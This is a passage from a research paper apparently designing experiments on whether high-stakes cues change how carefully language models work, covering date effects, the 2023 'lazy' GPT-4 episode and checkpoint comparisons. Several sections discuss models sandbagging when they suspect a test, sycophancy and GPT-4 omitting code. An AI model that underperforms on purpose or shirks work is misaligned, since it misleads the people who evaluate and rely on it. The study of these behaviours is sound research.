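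A change in wording can also alter an answer by accident. Many developers' chat templates, which format a conversation into the text a model reads, insert today's date before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date and ran six open models on four benchmarks, using settings that always gave the same output for the same prompt. The table compares answers to the same question under two dates between 2024 and 2026, averaged over many pairs of dates.

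| Model | Average change in length | Answers whose text changed | Answers that switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 27% | 68% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 81% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 68% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 68% | 6.3% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 11% | 69% | 5.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5% | 38% | 2.7% |

Overall scores moved much less, typically by 2.3 percentage points, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. That is close to the average change of about 2.1 points that switches in random directions would produce, given 96 questions per test and the median switch rate of 6.6 per cent.

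Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, found larger differences when they ran nine models with every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions, 4.8 on programming and 7.8 on primary-school mathematics. Two ordinary dates would differ by less. In one model, accuracy varied about as much across six rewordings of the system prompt as it did across dates, which suggests that dates have no special effect.

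Running the payroll message a thousand times with and without its stakes sentence would give a precise estimate of the difference between those two prompts, but that difference would still include any accidental effect of the wording. An experimenter therefore needs to test many versions of the sentence on many tasks. Accidental effects should improve the results in some versions and worsen them in others, whereas a learned sensitivity to stakes should usually change the results in the same direction.

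### Suspected tests and internal states

An offer of a trillion dollars is implausible, so a model might treat it as a sign of a test. If training has taught the model to put more effort into tests, its answer could improve without any concern for the money or the user. The model could also become more cautious if it treats the prompt as a test of its behaviour.

Experiments with tips and threats give little support to the idea that models answer more accurately when they suspect a test. Meincke and colleagues used prompts that look very artificial, including a trillion-dollar tip and a threat of shutdown, and neither of these reliably raised scores. But the questions came from well-known multiple-choice benchmarks and may have looked like a test even without the additions. A model that tries harder on tests would then have tried hard in every condition, and the experiment would have missed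 any effect that stakes have in ordinary conversation.

The effect of a stakes cue should depend on how artificial the prompt seems if it comes from suspicion of a test, and on how much the user stands to lose if it comes from a habit learned from annotators. A remark that payroll runs tonight is more believable than a promise of a trillion dollars and gives a better reason to check the program, so suspicion would be the better explanation if the promise had the larger effect. An experimenter could also tell the model that the request is part of a test, which should shrink the gap between prompts with and without the cue if the cue had worked only by arousing suspicion.

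A model that suspects it is being tested can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if a high score would bring unwanted consequences, such as restrictions on its use. A stakes cue might then change the result by making the prompt seem more or less like a test.

An emotional prompt might instead work by activating the model's internal representation of an emotion. Researchers can look for patterns of activity in a network that correspond to a concept such as fear, then strengthen or weaken them while the model works. If the payroll message activated something like desperation, the model might check its fix again, or it might settle for the first one that passed the tests. The experiments with threats and emotional sentences do not show which would happen.

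If such a state is responsible, strengthening it artificially should change the model's work even when the user is only curious, and suppressing it should remove the effect of the payroll sentence. These results would show how the cue acts but not where the connection came from. Pretraining could have linked desperate messages to hasty work, and preference training could have strengthened or reversed that link.

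### The "lazy" GPT-4 of 2023

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. It gave simplified answers, refused some tasks and, according to Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, told users to do work that it still knew how to do. OpenAI said that it had not updated the model since 11 November. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* quotes the company as saying that the change "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking for a fix. OpenAI also said that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style and refusal behaviour, and that problems affecting only some prompts are hard to detect.

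If the model had not changed since November, a change in its prompts, such as the date, might explain the pattern. Some users proposed that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people do less in December, an idea that became known as the winter break hypothesis.

Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested whether the date affects the length of answers by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with a May date and with a December date in the system prompt. Willison (2023) quotes him as reporting an average of 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers for each. The difference was about 5 per cent, and by his statistical test, the probability that one so large would arise by chance was less than one in four million.

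DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports an objection from Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, that the lengths of the answers were not normally distributed. This is a smaller problem than it may seem, because averages of 477 answers are close to normally distributed unless a few answers are extremely long. A bigger weakness is that Lynch used only one task and one date for each season. His result suggests that the two prompts led to answers of different lengths, but not that December was the reason. Zahran and colleagues later found that randomly chosen dates also change the length of answers, though they compared individual outputs instead of averages over hundreds. A difference in length also doesn't establish a difference in quality, because a shorter program can be just as complete.

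CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the test's result, while TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reported that others had succeeded. Zaharia thought people might write in less detail in December and the model might have learned this, but he considered the difference small enough to be chance.

The best later evidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found no consistent trend in multiple-choice accuracy over the year. Two models' scores moved in the same direction on a given date only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This rules out a strong seasonal pattern shared by the models but not a dip confined to December. If every model did worse on every December date and the other dates were random, the figure would be only about 54 per cent. Multiple-choice accuracy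 is also a poor measure of whether a model leaves out code. Nobody has established the winter break effect or clearly refuted it for GPT-4 Turbo.

*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, a report from the AI programming tool Aider, measured omissions more directly, using 89 tasks in which the model had to move a function within a large file. GPT-4 Turbo passed 20 per cent of the tasks and, in 12 of them, left comments such as "…add logic here…" in place of code. When Aider asked for the edits as unified diffs, a common format that lists the lines to remove and add, the pass rate rose to 61 per cent and the number of tasks with such comments fell to 4. Scores fell in both formats when the prompt offered a $2,000 tip and said that the user was blind, had no hands and had a trauma about truncated code.

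The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 26 per cent of the tasks in the older format, although 28 per cent of the files were too large for it to read. It therefore passed about 36 per cent of the tasks it could attempt, while GPT-4 Turbo passed 20 per cent of all the tasks. The files the older model could read were smaller and probably easier, but the comparison is consistent with the complaint that GPT-4 Turbo left out more work.

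In January 2024, OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 Turbo that was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", according to its *New embedding models and API updates*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new model did better than its predecessor in the older edit format but worse with unified diffs. An experimenter who tried only one format could therefore have concluded that the model had improved or that it had got worse, depending on the format.

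Commercial services can change without notice. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers put the same questions to chatbots every day and also asked the Claude models when their training data ended. On some days, Claude Sonnet 5 answered August 2026 instead of January. Its comments on those days averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71, and it rated political reforms differently. A model's statements about its own training are unreliable, and comment length also varied on other days. Still, the changes coincided closely enough to suggest the service was running a different model or configuration under the same name.

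Someone who sent the curious payroll message one week and the desperate one the next could mistake a change in the service for sensitivity to stakes. Sending both messages in random order on the same days would remove any difference in the responses caused by the service change, but a difference caused by a habit learned in preference training would remain.

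## How an experiment could isolate the effect of preference training

Sending the messages in random order can show whether a finished model responds to stakes, but not which part of its training is responsible. To learn more, an experimenter can either run the same test on versions of an open model saved after each stage of training, or train copies of one model on preference data that differ only in whether careful answers win more often when the stakes are high. Both designs use the same cues and tasks. The first takes less compute and lets her study training as a developer carried it out, while the second lets her identify the cause.

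### The cues

| Cue | Payroll example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | The request alone | Baseline |
| High stakes | "Payroll runs on this program tonight, and my job depends on it." | Main test |
| Low stakes | "I'm only curious how such programs go wrong, but I'd still like the right fix." | Whether the model does less |
| Filler | "I'm writing this from the kitchen table, and the radio is on next door." | Effect of any added sentence |
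| Effort request | "Please test the fix thoroughly and make sure that it is right." | Check that the work can improve |
| Implicit stakes | The file sits in a folder called "payroll-live", and the attached schedule shows a run tonight | Whether the model responds to stakes that nobody points out |

The main comparisons, high stakes against filler and low stakes against filler, show separately whether the model does more for the payroll user and less for the curious one. The filler should have as many tokens as the stakes cues. It should not flatter the model or suggest that the program is fine, because Wang found that praise in a filler sentence changes the result by itself.

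In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, responses written after a similar request for effort won 77 per cent of blind comparisons, so this request should be the condition most likely to improve responses here. If a model does no better after the request, the tasks may leave no room for extra effort, and finding no effect of stakes would be weak evidence that the model ignores them. This check is weaker for a base model, which may not treat the request as an instruction.

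The implicit version is closest to how people usually write. Its low-stakes counterpart puts the same program in a folder of tutorial exercises, with an equally long schedule that lists no run tonight. A model that responds to "my job depends on it" but not to the schedule may have learned to react to pleading.

The experiment should use many wordings of each cue, perhaps 20, and pair every task with every cue. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) compares 41 harmfully framed tasks with 35 neutrally framed ones across Olmo 3 checkpoints. Each task has only one framing, so a difference between the groups could come from the tasks themselves.

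### Tasks and outcomes

The tasks should contain errors that a model would probably miss if it answered quickly but catch if it checked. For example, a payroll program could pass the tests supplied with it but miscount shifts that cross midnight. A spreadsheet total could leave out the last row, or two documents could give different dates for the same meeting. The right answer must be the same for every user. Some tasks should contain no error, so that a model can't score well by always reporting one.

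To keep the log-odds steady, the model should get between about a fifth and four-fifths of the tasks right at every stage. For a base model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, that means short programs and documents. The experimenter should choose the tasks using one set of runs and measure the effect with another. Otherwise, some tasks will qualify by luck, and their scores will change when she runs them again.

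She should name one main outcome in advance, and the share of answers with errors is the best candidate. The other three help explain it:

- **Checks performed.** Only checks that could reveal the error should count.
- **Tokens.** The count should include reasoning, and the limit should be high enough that longer answers are not cut short.
- **Blind win rate.** Judges should compare the answers in both orders without seeing the cue. The experimenter should also remove phrases such as "since payroll runs tonight", which would give it away.

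Even blind judges can favour answers for reasons other than quality. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a simple preference model chose the post-trained model's answer over the base model's in 86 per cent of pairs. The paper concludes that this was almost entirely a preference for answers with more citations. A judge could similarly favour the payroll user's answer because it contains more caveats or test output, so a higher win rate would be weak evidence of better work unless the answers also had fewer errors.

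### Running the test at each stage

Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are good candidates because their developers released checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning on checked answers. The experimenter would run every combination of task, cue and checkpoint, with the same sampling settings and the same date in the prompt, then fit

log-odds of a correct answer = task + stage + cue + (cue × stage)

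The last term measures how much the cue's effect differs between stages. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, it estimates the change in the log-odds gap, which, by the earlier argument, is what preference training adds. Slama and colleagues fitted a model of the same form to test whether preferences for donation recipients mattered more on some tasks than on others. They also called for research into the stage of training at which such behaviour emerges.

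In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison for sycophancy. They tested Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 at each stage of training, measuring whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, or flattered people asking for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. They conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

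In one of those four cases, the relative contribution of the two training stages depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions 72.1 per cent of the time as a base model, 84.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0 per cent after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning contributed much more than DPO in percentage points (12.7 against 7.2) but only slightly more in log-odds (0.77 against 0.72), because each stage roughly doubled the odds of agreement. The general conclusion still holds, since the score did not rise in the other five comparisons.

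Results from Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 also show why an experiment needs checkpoints from immediately before and after preference training. The largest rise in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came from the reinforcement learning that followed DPO. The rate at which SmolLM3 gave up correct answers was 65.9 per cent in the base model, 24.5 per cent after midtraining and 53.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Comparing only the base and fine-tuned models would suggest that fine-tuning lowered the rate, but fine-tuning more than doubled the rate from its level after midtraining.

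### Prompting a base model

A chat template contains markers that a base model may never have seen, so a poor answer could reflect the format rather than a lack of care. Format distorted a comparison of base and post-trained models in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which added cues such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and measured how often models abandoned a correct answer for the suggested wrong one. In chat format, post-training seemed to make four of six models more likely to do so. But four of the six base models hardly ever answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When both versions of each model read plain text, the apparent increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it.

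The experimenter should give every checkpoint the same plain-text prompt, such as a page headed "Question" that stops after the word "Answer". She should also test the later checkpoints in chat format, since that is how people use them, but compare them with the base model only in plain text.

Worked examples in the prompt can make a base model's answers more consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) puts three examples before each prompt, once with their lists and bold text and once without, to separate the effect of formatting from that of content. In an experiment that varies the stakes of a request, the examples should not mention stakes and should all show the same level of care. An example that paired an urgent request with a thorough answer would teach the base model the pattern under study.

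Some answers will still be malformed. Yang and colleagues used another model to filter out their base models' incoherent answers on one benchmark, and reported results with and without those answers. Reporting both is sensible here too, because a cue might make malformed answers more likely. Dropping them would hide that effect, while counting them as errors would exaggerate the loss of care.

An experiment could also train the base model very lightly. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. In chat format, the model then followed cues at least as often as the Tülu 3 checkpoint trained on 939,000 examples. If similarly light training produced a gap between the payroll and curious users, the gap would more likely come from a pretraining habit that the chat format brought out than from the examples.

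Finally, the experimenter can use the fixed-text comparison suggested earlier, measuring how probable each checkpoint finds the same careful and quick texts:

G = ln[π(careful | high) / π(quick | high)] − ln[π(careful | low) / π(quick | low)]

Under the ideal formula for DPO, G changes between the SFT and DPO checkpoints only if the reward for care depends on the cue. This method needs no judge and works even if a model rarely produces a usable answer. But small differences in the probability of each word add up over a long text, so the method needs many pairs of texts, preferably written by the SFT checkpoint. It also shows only which texts the model assigns higher probability, not whether the model would find the midnight bug.

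### Why a difference between stages is only suggestive

If the gap grows between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, something in the DPO stage caused the growth, but that stage introduced new prompts, answers and labels and more training all at once. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) discusses the rise in sycophancy at Olmo 3's DPO stage, where researchers found no obvious sycophantic signal in the data. Removing 30,000 pairs picked out by a detector reduced the behaviour only slightly. The suggested explanation is that Olmo 3 learned the relative differences between the strong and weak models that wrote the answers, and it could learn a gap in care in the same way.

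Cue effects can also grow during a training stage that uses no preference data. Gupta and colleagues compared DPO checkpoints with the final checkpoints, which were trained from them using rewards based on checked answers. The effect of cues increased in 12 of 13 tests.

Preference training could still be the cause of a gap that appears before a model goes through it. Yang and colleagues point out that other models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tülu 3 could learn from their answers to take more care over urgent requests, and this behavior would appear at the SFT stage even if it began with another company's annotators.

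Looking at individual tasks could strengthen the comparison. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training and measures how well an earlier checkpoint predicts on which items the final model will respond to pressure, beyond what its answers without pressure predict. If the stakes cue helped with the same tasks in the base model and the DPO checkpoint, the effect would be more likely to be inherited from the base model than if the cue helped with different tasks.

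Retraining on altered preference data gives much stronger evidence. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a habit that OLMo 2 acquired during DPO. When the user added a harmless formatting instruction, the model sometimes complied with requests it should have refused. They ranked the 378,341 preference pairs by how closely each matched the change in the model's internal activity, altered the top 30,000, and retrained from the SFT checkpoint. Removing those pairs cut the behaviour by 63 per cent, and switching their labels cut it by 78 per cent. Real preference data had therefore taught the model to respond to a detail that should not have mattered. An experimenter who found a stakes gap at the DPO stage could remove or relabel the pairs whose prompts mention stakes, then retrain in the same way.

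### Following a trade-off through training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, also ran the training themselves, varying the starting model, the preference data and the method. They studied the trade-off between honesty and kindness. In a typical question, somebody has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates one star out of five. The model chooses what the speaker would say from four descriptive words and their negations.

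Murthy and colleagues fitted these choices with a model developed for human politeness, in which the value of a remark is

U = ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre

The three terms represent how well the listener can infer the true rating, how good the remark makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights ω show how much each term matters. People trying to be both honest and kind about a bad cake tend to say something indirect, such as "not amazing".

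They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They estimated the weights at evenly spaced checkpoints for each of the eight combinations. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Training on HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on kindness than training on UltraFeedback, but the starting model seemed to matter more than the data or method.

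An experimenter studying stakes should therefore save most checkpoints early in training and use more than one starting model. The results also suggest that preference data can change how a model weighs competing aims, but they do not show which feature of the data was responsible, because UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts, answers and labels. Murthy and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers before preference training, so imitation could explain part of the difference. Both models were already instruction-tuned, so their starting weights may reflect earlier preference training.

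### Training on linked, shuffled and reversed preferences

To isolate the link between stakes and care, the preference sets must be the same in every other respect. The experimenter could build them as follows:

1. Take one SFT checkpoint and several thousand tasks. For each task, have the checkpoint write many answers, and keep one careful answer and one quick one.
2. Add a high-stakes cue to a random half of the prompts and a low-stakes cue to the rest.
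3. Label the pairs in three ways, giving the linked, shuffled and reversed sets shown below.
4. Train copies of the checkpoint on each set, with the same order of examples, settings and number of updates.
5. Run the cue experiment on every copy, using new tasks and new wordings.

| Preference set | Careful answer wins at high stakes | Careful answer wins at low stakes | Overall | Predicted change in log-odds gap at β = 1 |
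|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 80% | 40% | 60% | +1.79 |
| Shuffled | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Reversed | 40% | 80% | 60% | −1.79 |

The predictions concern the choice between careful and quick answers. Real training will usually fall short of them, so the important result is the order of the gaps. If the linked copies end up with the largest gap, the reversed copies with the smallest and the shuffled copies in between, the link in the labels caused the difference, because all the copies began with the same habits from pretraining and saw the same text, and careful answers won equally often in all three sets. Uneven generalisation from serious-sounding prompts would also affect the shuffled copies, so it can't explain the difference either.

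*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses a similar shuffled control to study a different question. The control keeps the prompts, the number and order of examples, and the amount of training the same, and changes only which label goes with which prompt.

Reversing the labels also has a precedent. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote sequences of numbers, and a second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, scored them. DPO on the resulting pairs tended to raise the first copy's preference for that animal, and DPO with the labels swapped tended to lower it, though the effect was weak for pandas. If labels on meaningless numbers can transmit a preference, a judging model could also pass on habits that the experimenter never intended, so she should assign the labels by rule.

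The reversed set exchanges the win rates for high and low stakes. Magistrali and colleagues instead swapped every label, but doing that to the linked set would make careful answers win only 40 per cent of the time overall, and the model would learn to be less careful as well as to reverse the link.

The test prompts should include cues that did not appear in training. If all the training cues mention jobs, some test cues should mention an exam, a medical appointment or a legal deadline, and others should leave the stakes implicit. A copy that responds only to the word "job" has learned much less than the argument about annotators implies.

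Such a clear link could make the result too easy to get. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) builds four training sets from the same source, each with a different correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the answers. An experimenter could likewise use links of 80 against 40 per cent, 70 against 50 and 65 against 55, then mix each into ordinary preference data. This would show how strong and how common the link must be before a model learns it.

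The researcher should also have annotators judge these pairs with randomly assigned cues, then train some copies of the model on their choices and others on a shuffled version of those choices. The sets labelled by rule test whether a model can learn a link between cue and quality from training, but only the annotators' choices can show whether people's judgments contain that link.

None of this would show why a commercial model responds to stakes. Its developer may have used stronger or weaker links, a much larger model, several rounds of preference training, or further reinforcement learning, any of which could change the result. Outsiders can test the finished model but usually can't get the checkpoint from just before preference training. The developer could run the stage comparison internally and also retrain that checkpoint with the relevant labels shuffled.

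### How many trials the experiment needs

Suppose the model gets 80 per cent of tasks right with the filler and 82 per cent with the high-stakes cue. For a test at the 5 per cent significance level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the number of independent trials per cue is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000

The number falls quickly for larger effects. A difference between 80 and 85 per cent would need only about 900 trials per cue.

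Testing whether the cue's effect changed between the SFT and DPO checkpoints takes more trials, because the estimate combines the random error of four averages instead of two. Detecting a change from zero at the SFT checkpoint to 2 points at the DPO checkpoint takes about 12,000 trials for each combination of cue and checkpoint, or 48,000 in total.

Pairing by task can considerably reduce the number of tasks needed. If the model attempts the same tasks with both cues, tasks it always fails or always solves add no noise to the difference. Suppose the model answers each task once with each cue, and is right only with the high-stakes cue on 6 per cent of tasks and only with the filler on 4 per cent. The difference is still 2 points, but detecting it takes about 2,000 tasks instead of 6,000. Pairing would not help if whether the model got a task right with one cue were unrelated to whether it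 got it right with the other. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint reduces noise in the same way.

Adding new tasks provides more information than repeating the same ones, because answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. For example, running 100 tasks 60 times each gives 6,000 answers. If differences between tasks account for 40 per cent of the variation in success, those answers give an estimate of average accuracy only as precise as one from roughly 240 answers to separate tasks.

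Pairing removes the part of this problem that comes from difficulty, but the cue may also help more with some tasks than with others. Suppose its true effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. The number of tasks needed to detect an average effect of 2 points is then roughly as follows:

| Answers per task with each cue | Tasks | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 7,600 |
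| 20 | 380 | 15,000 |
| Unlimited | 200 | – |

With fewer than about 200 tasks, no number of answers per task would be enough. But building 3,800 tasks with planted errors is hard, so 20 answers to each of 400 tasks may be the better compromise.

The analysis has to account for observations that share a prompt or question. Xiao and Aranguri took 100 answers to each of 120 prompts and calculated the uncertainty in their results by resampling the prompts instead of treating the 12,000 answers as independent. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their item-level tests don't account for several items sharing a question, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

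The experiment also needs many wordings of each sentence. If an irrelevant change of wording typically moves the average score by 2 points, comparing one high-stakes sentence with one filler sentence can't establish a 2-point effect, however many tasks the experimenter uses. Averaging over 20 wordings of each would reduce the error from wording to about 0.6 points.

The training design also needs several trained copies per set, because two copies trained on the same data in a different order can behave differently. If the cue's effect varies between copies with a standard deviation of 2 points, six copies per set would be enough to detect a 4-point difference in that effect between the linked and reversed sets.

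Shuffled copies can also provide a simple test that does not rely on assumptions about how results vary. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compares real preference weights with ten random reassignments in each of four settings. In every setting, the real weights increased preference for the favoured responses more than all ten reassignments did. In a single setting, the real weights would rank first among the eleven by chance about 9 per cent of the time. An experimenter with one linked copy would need at least 19 shuffled copies to reduce that probability to 5 per cent.

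### Reading the results

In the table, the gap is the difference in the log-odds of a correct answer between the high-stakes cue and the filler. Several patterns can occur together, which probably means there is more than one cause.

| Result | Cause it supports |
|---|---|
| The base model shows the gap, and later stages leave it unchanged | Imitation of how people write when more is at stake |
| The base model shows the gap in chat format only after about 200 ordinary assistant examples | A habit from pretraining that the chat format brings out |
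| The gap first appears after full supervised fine-tuning and stays the same | Imitation of the answers in that data, which preference-trained models may have written |
| The gap grows at the preference stage, and retraining without the pairs that mention stakes removes the growth | A link between stakes and care in the preference data |
| The gap grows at the preference stage, and removing those pairs makes no difference | Something else in that stage, such as uneven generalisation or differences between the models that wrote the answers |
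| The gap first appears after reinforcement learning on checked answers | Shortcuts learned from length penalties or other rewards at that stage |
| The filler helps as much as the high-stakes cue, compared with no cue | Added text or a change of wording |
| The effort request reduces errors, but the stakes cues do not | Obedience without sensitivity to stakes |
| Tokens and win rate rise with stakes, but errors stay the same | Longer or better-presented answers |
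| Explicit stakes reduce errors, but implicit stakes do not | A reaction to pleading, or suspicion of a test |
| The linked and reversed copies move in opposite directions, but the released model has no gap | Preference training can create the gap but did not do so in that model |
| The linked, shuffled and reversed copies all become more careful by the same amount | A general preference for care, without the link to stakes |
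| Even the effort request changes nothing in the instruction-tuned models | None, because the tasks may leave no room for effort to help |
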